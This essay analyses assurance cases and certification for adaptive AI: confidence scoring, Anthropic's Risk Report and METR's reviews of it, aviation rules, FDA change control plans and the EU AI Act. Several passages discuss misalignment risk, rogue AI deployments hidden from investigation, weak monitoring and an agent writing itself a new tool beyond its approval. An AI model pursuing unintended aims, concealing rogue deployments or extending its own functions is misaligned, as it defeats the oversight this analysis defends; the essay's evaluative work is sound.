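Abeywickrama and colleagues mention three ways to quantify confidence in a claim. A Bayesian network assigns probabilities to the claims and recalculates them as evidence arrives. Dempster–Shafer theory lets an assessor leave part of her belief undecided. She might put 0.7 on the claim, 0.1 against it and 0.2 on neither, so her confidence lies between 0.7 and 0.9. The Baconian approach counts how many of the known defeaters engineers have eliminated, say eight out of ten. That count is not a probability, and the two remaining defeaters may be more serious than the other eight together.

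In the continuous-assurance framework, a goal reopens if its confidence score falls below a threshold such as 0.95. Confidence in the top claim can be low even when every goal meets its threshold. If the top claim needs 20 goals to hold and confidence in each is 0.95, confidence that all of them hold is about 0.36 when the goals are independent. It is zero in the worst case, where no two goals ever fail together.

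Some of the scores also come from judgement alone. For example, engineers have to judge how likely it is that they have thought of every hazard, because no set of measurements gives that probability. A hazard they missed has no goal, monitor or score. Automatically updating the rest of the case, however often, does not remove this uncertainty.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* expresses confidence in words. The part on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, contains eight main claims. The third is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". Each of the four supporting claims is weaker. Experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests each make such misalignment unlikely, while experience with training processes designed to be adversarial and the training processes actually used each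 make it somewhat unlikely.

Several weak reasons to believe a system is aligned can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a flaw. Suppose a reader starts at even odds of misalignment and each reason divides those odds by three. Four independent reasons reduce the probability of misalignment to about 1.2 per cent. If all four depend on the same mistaken idea of what misalignment looks like, they count as one reason, and the probability is 25 per cent. The first of the four applies evidence from older models to newer ones, so it also depends on the assumption that the change did no harm.

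### METR's review of the risk report

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed these claims for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

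They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which makes a finding of low risk weaker evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a method gives a result of "low" in 90 per cent of cases where the risk is low, but also in 70 per cent of cases where it is high. A reader who was 80 per cent sure of low risk beforehand should be only 84 per cent sure after that result.

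Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report gave the reviewers a worse impression of its monitoring than the public evidence did. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch errors but isn't independent, since Claude models are being assessed.

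The premise that AI models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe can become false with the next model, because AI companies are working to make their models more capable. Most premises in an engineering argument are ones the manufacturer wants to keep true, such as that a brake will last. Anthropic itself lists the possibility that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from the models the company had deployed by summer 2025 to be "very low, but not fully negligible", and a year later the company described the risk as "low".

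In a June progress report, METR (2026) made a similar judgement with an explicit time limit. It judged that AI agents could not yet hide a large rogue deployment (agents running without permission) from an active investigation by the company. However, it expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It therefore favours periodic assessments of a whole company over the usual assessment of one model at its release.

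An engineer could treat limited capability as a monitored assumption and reopen the case when a model crosses a set threshold, but it is hard to know when that has happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covers the danger that models will automate research and development. METR had extensive access to non-public data and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If experts with that much access can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, a program that monitors test scores can't be trusted to settle it.

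A conclusion can also be right when the argument for it is poor. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating research and development was very low. Part of the evidence was a survey on use of the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic's summary had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

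The right conclusion may have been enough for a decision about Opus 4.6. The weak argument matters more for the next model, because a company is likely to reuse the old reasoning in a new report, and the later evidence about Opus 4.6 does not apply to a more capable successor.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can yet audit such arguments. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't usually make standardised claims that somebody could verify or falsify. Cotra adds that it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even for a few months. Anthropic's numbered claims are better structured, since a critic can attack them one at a time, but a claim that something is "somewhat unlikely" is still difficult to prove wrong.

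### New numbers in an old argument

The main objection to updating assurance cases automatically is that a program updates the numbers without checking the reasoning. ENTRUST could insert a new measurement result a hundred times in one mission, and each updated argument would still use an average as if it were a minimum. The recent dates might make the case look better maintained than it is.

Defenders of automation can reply that copying every result by hand is worse, because the numbers go out of date and engineers have less time to think about the argument. Abeywickrama and colleagues want to automate claims with little impact and have people handle those with high stakes. ENTRUST also stores every version of the case, so auditors can examine past decisions and an operator can be asked to approve a major reconfiguration before it takes effect.

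The reply is sound but incomplete, because something has to prompt the people to look. A monitor can detect a broken assumption but not a bad inference. Reviews of the reasoning therefore need their own schedule, and should also follow events such as an incident or the introduction of a more capable model. For example, a program could update Anthropic's case for the next model by attaching good new alignment scores to every relevant claim, even if the limit on capabilities, which mattered most to METR's reviewers, no longer held. An argument that depends on such a limit should include it as a premise, together with the result that would invalidate it and a date after which nobody may rely on it without a new assessment.

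## Certifying a system that will change after approval

Certification is a formal decision, by a public authority or a body it recognises, that a product meets stated requirements. Assurance doesn't depend on such a decision, since engineers can have good evidence for a system that no authority has examined. A certified system can still be unsafe if its requirements didn't cover a hazard. When a self-adaptive system changes, the evidence for it can quickly weaken, but the certificate stays in force until it expires or someone withdraws it.

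### Why a certificate names a version

Aircraft makers usually follow a standard called DO-178C to show regulators that their software is acceptable. Suppose a warning must sound when the landing gear is up, the flaps are set for landing and the aircraft is below 500 feet. Engineers trace this requirement to more detailed ones, then to lines of code and to tests. For the most critical software, they must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes at least four tests, one in which all three conditions hold and three in which a different condition fails each time while the other two hold.

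The test records identify the exact version of the software. If a programmer changes 500 feet to 600, engineers work out which requirements, code and tests the change affects, repeat that part of the work and seek approval for the new version. The rules allow updates, but somebody has to examine each one before it is used in flight.

Engineers cannot trace a neural network's behaviour from requirement to code, because the behaviour comes from the weights and they cannot trace any single weight to a requirement. The program that runs the network may be a few hundred lines of arithmetic, and a handful of images can exercise every line without showing which pedestrians the network misses.

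Adaptive flight control faced the same rules earlier. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, blamed the certification process for keeping controllers that learn in flight out of commercial use after five decades of research. Only gain scheduling, which switches between gains that engineers chose beforehand, had partly succeeded. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, written for NASA, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) surveyed adaptive and intelligent algorithms and the obstacles to certifying each type. They traced the difficulty to the idea that engineers must completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates.

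One option is the Simplex design, in which a certified controller takes over when an untrusted one reaches a safety boundary. Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, considers this roughly certifiable for an intact aircraft. Adaptation would help most in an emergency, but a damaged aircraft may need to fly outside the boundary, so the takeover would have to be disabled. Rushby thinks an automatic switch to this unguarded mode would be impossible to certify, and expects that pilots would never use a manual one.

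### Aviation guidance on machine learning

The first industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, which SAE International and EUROCAE are writing together, avoids the problem by excluding systems that learn in use. The draft described in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only models trained offline on labelled examples. It also excludes functions above Level C on a criticality scale that runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The draft treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which either passes or fails qualification.

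The two bodies had planned to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing the regulations and published a first proposal in November 2025, for AI that assists people or cooperates with them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026, and in September the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that extends coverage to reinforcement learning and operations with no person present.

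These documents don't give aircraft makers a settled route for approving a model that retrains itself in flight, but they do recognise that a fixed model can become unsafe. EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants, among other things, how they will detect drift and falling performance after deployment.

### Approving the changes in advance

The main alternative is to approve a range of changes together with the first version. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and a maker normally needs a new review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed makers to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Changes that follow the approved plan need no further submission. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 divides a plan for AI software into three parts:

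- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make, all within the device's intended use.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with the pass marks fixed beforehand.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

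The plan sets out rules that a regulator has approved for deciding whether an update can be released. For example, with invented numbers, suppose a model looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and the approved version finds 460 of 500 cases in a sealed test set. Under the plan, the maker may retrain the weights on images from new scanners, but may not change the type of network, the patient group or the purpose. A new version must find at least as many cases overall, raise false alarms on no more than 10 per cent of healthy patients, and score no more than 3 points below the approved version on any type of scanner.

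The maker retrains the model, which now finds 465 cases and keeps false alarms at 8 per cent. On portable scanners, however, it finds 68 of 80 cases (85 per cent), while the approved version found 72 (90 per cent). The update fails, and the old version stays in use. The four-case difference could be due to chance, but the plan puts the burden of proof on the new version. To loosen the limit or use the model on children, the maker has to go back to the FDA.

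As with any other update gate, small losses could add up if the protocol compared each update only with the previous version. The maker also needs fresh test cases, because reused ones make later versions look better than they are.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a single law that covers many kinds of product. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements.

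A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the initial assessment must have covered those changes.

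This resembles the FDA's plan, but often without a regulator's review. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers assess their own systems in most of the high-risk areas that the Act itself lists, with biometrics the main exception. The same company can then write the list of permitted changes, judge whether it is adequate and decide whether each update falls within it. Article 43(4) also sets no limit on how broad the list may be. Technical standards could set one, but they are late.

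Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk from feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. Suppose a model chooses which patients to scan from two groups, and 10 in every 100 people in each group are ill. The model sends 80 per cent of group A for a scan but 40 per cent of group B, and is no better than chance at picking out the ill within each group. If the records count everyone without a scan as healthy, they show 8 cases per 100 people in group A and 4 in group B. A model retrained on these records will estimate group B's risk at half of group A's, and may select even fewer of its members for scans. To reduce this risk, the provider could scan a random sample of the patients the model does not select.

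None of these high-risk rules applies yet. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union amended the Act in July through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which attributes part of the compliance burden to late standards and late national arrangements for assessment. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, the rules for the areas listed in the Act, such as hiring, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. The amendments left the exception for learning systems unchanged.

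Systems in the listed areas that are on the market by December 2027 come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives providers a reason to avoid changing old systems, or to call the changes minor. It is also unclear how to treat an old system that keeps learning, because it never had an initial assessment in which its provider could have planned the changes.

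Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as aviation's response to the Act's high-risk requirements. The July amendments moved machinery into the same category as aircraft, that of products with separate rules.

### Three changes under three regimes

The regimes differ most when the change itself doesn't exist yet at the time of approval. The table shows whether each change could go ahead without a new review:

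| Change | Draft aviation standard with DO-178C | FDA change control plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm threshold retuned between 0.4 and 0.6 | Yes, if engineers verified the whole range | Yes, if the plan includes it | Yes, if planned or if compliance is unaffected |
| Weights updated every night | No | Possible, if every version passes the protocol | Yes, if planned and assessed in advance |
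| Agent writes itself a new tool | No | Very unlikely | Probably not, if the tool affects compliance or purpose |

The threshold is easy to certify because engineers can test the system at 0.4, 0.6 and many points between. Approving the range amounts to approving a slightly larger fixed system, much as with gain scheduling in aircraft.

Nightly updates are harder because nobody can test next month's weights today. The regulator can approve only the procedure that will test them, and even rare errors in that procedure add up over 365 updates a year. The test also needs new cases with confirmed diagnoses every night, which a hospital may not have if confirmation takes weeks.

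When an agent creates a new tool after approval, the provider can't even know in advance which test to use. Suppose an agent that books hospital appointments writes a program that reads laboratory results and ranks patients by urgency. The provider might have written "the agent may create tools" in its documentation, but it could not have assessed this tool. The recital also describes learning as automatically adapting how a system carries out its functions, but ranking patients is a new function. A regulator could still approve limits on what the agent can access. If the agent has no access to laboratory results, it can't build this tool, and engineers can verify the access rules before release.

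### Frozen versions or continuous approval?

Freezing a system at its approved version means the evidence for its approval still applies to the version people use. Investigators can reproduce a failure, every hospital runs the same model, and a mistake in an update can't reach them all overnight. An automatic update that caused one extra missed diagnosis a week at each of 500 hospitals would cause 500 in the first week.

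Even if a system is frozen after approval, new scanners, new patients and new diseases can make it less safe. Waiting for a review can also harm patients. If a known fault leads to two missed diagnoses a week and the review of the fix takes 13 weeks, 26 patients go undiagnosed in the meantime. In *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, Rushby (2009) makes a similar point about standards. Standards work well in conservative fields because they collect lessons from earlier systems, but are likely to work less well where technology changes faster than experience can accumulate.

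Supporters of continuous approval want checking to continue for as long as the system changes. In *Engineering Future Critical CPSs with Trustworthy GenAI Across the Lifecycle*, Bucaioni, Cicchetti and colleagues (2025) argue that assurance should become an interactive activity that involves people throughout, instead of a fixed exercise after development. They propose certification methods that keep assurance cases up to date as AI changes the system.

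A change control plan can weaken two principles the same researchers want to preserve: that every engineering decision has a responsible human, and that experts outside the design team do the checking. The outside experts examine the plan, but the maker then runs the tests and decides whether each update passes. A program might install an update overnight without anyone looking at it. Auditing past updates and setting an expiry date on the approval would help. Certificates issued by outside bodies under the AI Act last at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, but a model that updates nightly could go through more than 1,400 versions in four years.

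Advance approval therefore seems justified when the regulator can fix the test before seeing the change, and when new cases with known answers arrive fast enough to run the test. The X-ray model can meet both conditions if it retrains a few times a year. An agent that invents new functions meets neither, so freezing its set of tools is the better choice. Waymo's driverless cars fall in between, since their record is stronger evidence for the company's update process than for any single version.

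### When approved systems are joined

In aviation, the aircraft manufacturer must show that all the aircraft's systems work safely together, even if some already have their own approvals. The AI Act also names a responsible party in several situations. A manufacturer that sells an AI safety component with its product, under its own name, counts as the component's provider. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system counts as the provider of that system, and the original provider must then generally give the new one documentation, known limitations and access for testing. Component suppliers must agree in writing what information they will share, although most free and open-source suppliers are exempt.

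These rules work best when one party has clearly changed something. They are less clear when an agent writes a tool for itself while working for a hospital, because either the hospital or the agent's maker might count as having made the modification.

They also leave a gap when nobody has made an unapproved change. Suppose a hospital connects the X-ray model to another company's scheduling system, which reserves 10 urgent appointments for every 100 patients. The model used to mark 8 patients in 100 as urgent. After an update that follows its approved plan, it marks 12. Both systems are still within their approvals, but for every 100 patients, two of those marked urgent don't get an appointment in time.

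If the combination counts as a new AI system that the hospital has developed and put into service under its own name, the hospital becomes its provider and must assess it. Otherwise the hospital is only a deployer, a user of other companies' systems. It must monitor the systems, report serious incidents and stop using a system if it has reason to think the system poses a risk, but it doesn't have to test the pair before connecting them. Each provider must make its own system as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with other systems, which is hard to do when the provider doesn't know about the other system.

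Only the hospital knows about both systems, so it is the natural party to test them together. It needs the providers' help to do that well, because it doesn't control when the X-ray model changes. A contract could require the model's maker to announce any update that would mark more than 10 patients in 100 as urgent, and to wait until the hospital has adjusted the schedule before releasing it. The change control plan could include the same limit, so that the maker doesn't release an update that is safe for the model alone while another system still depends on the old behaviour.
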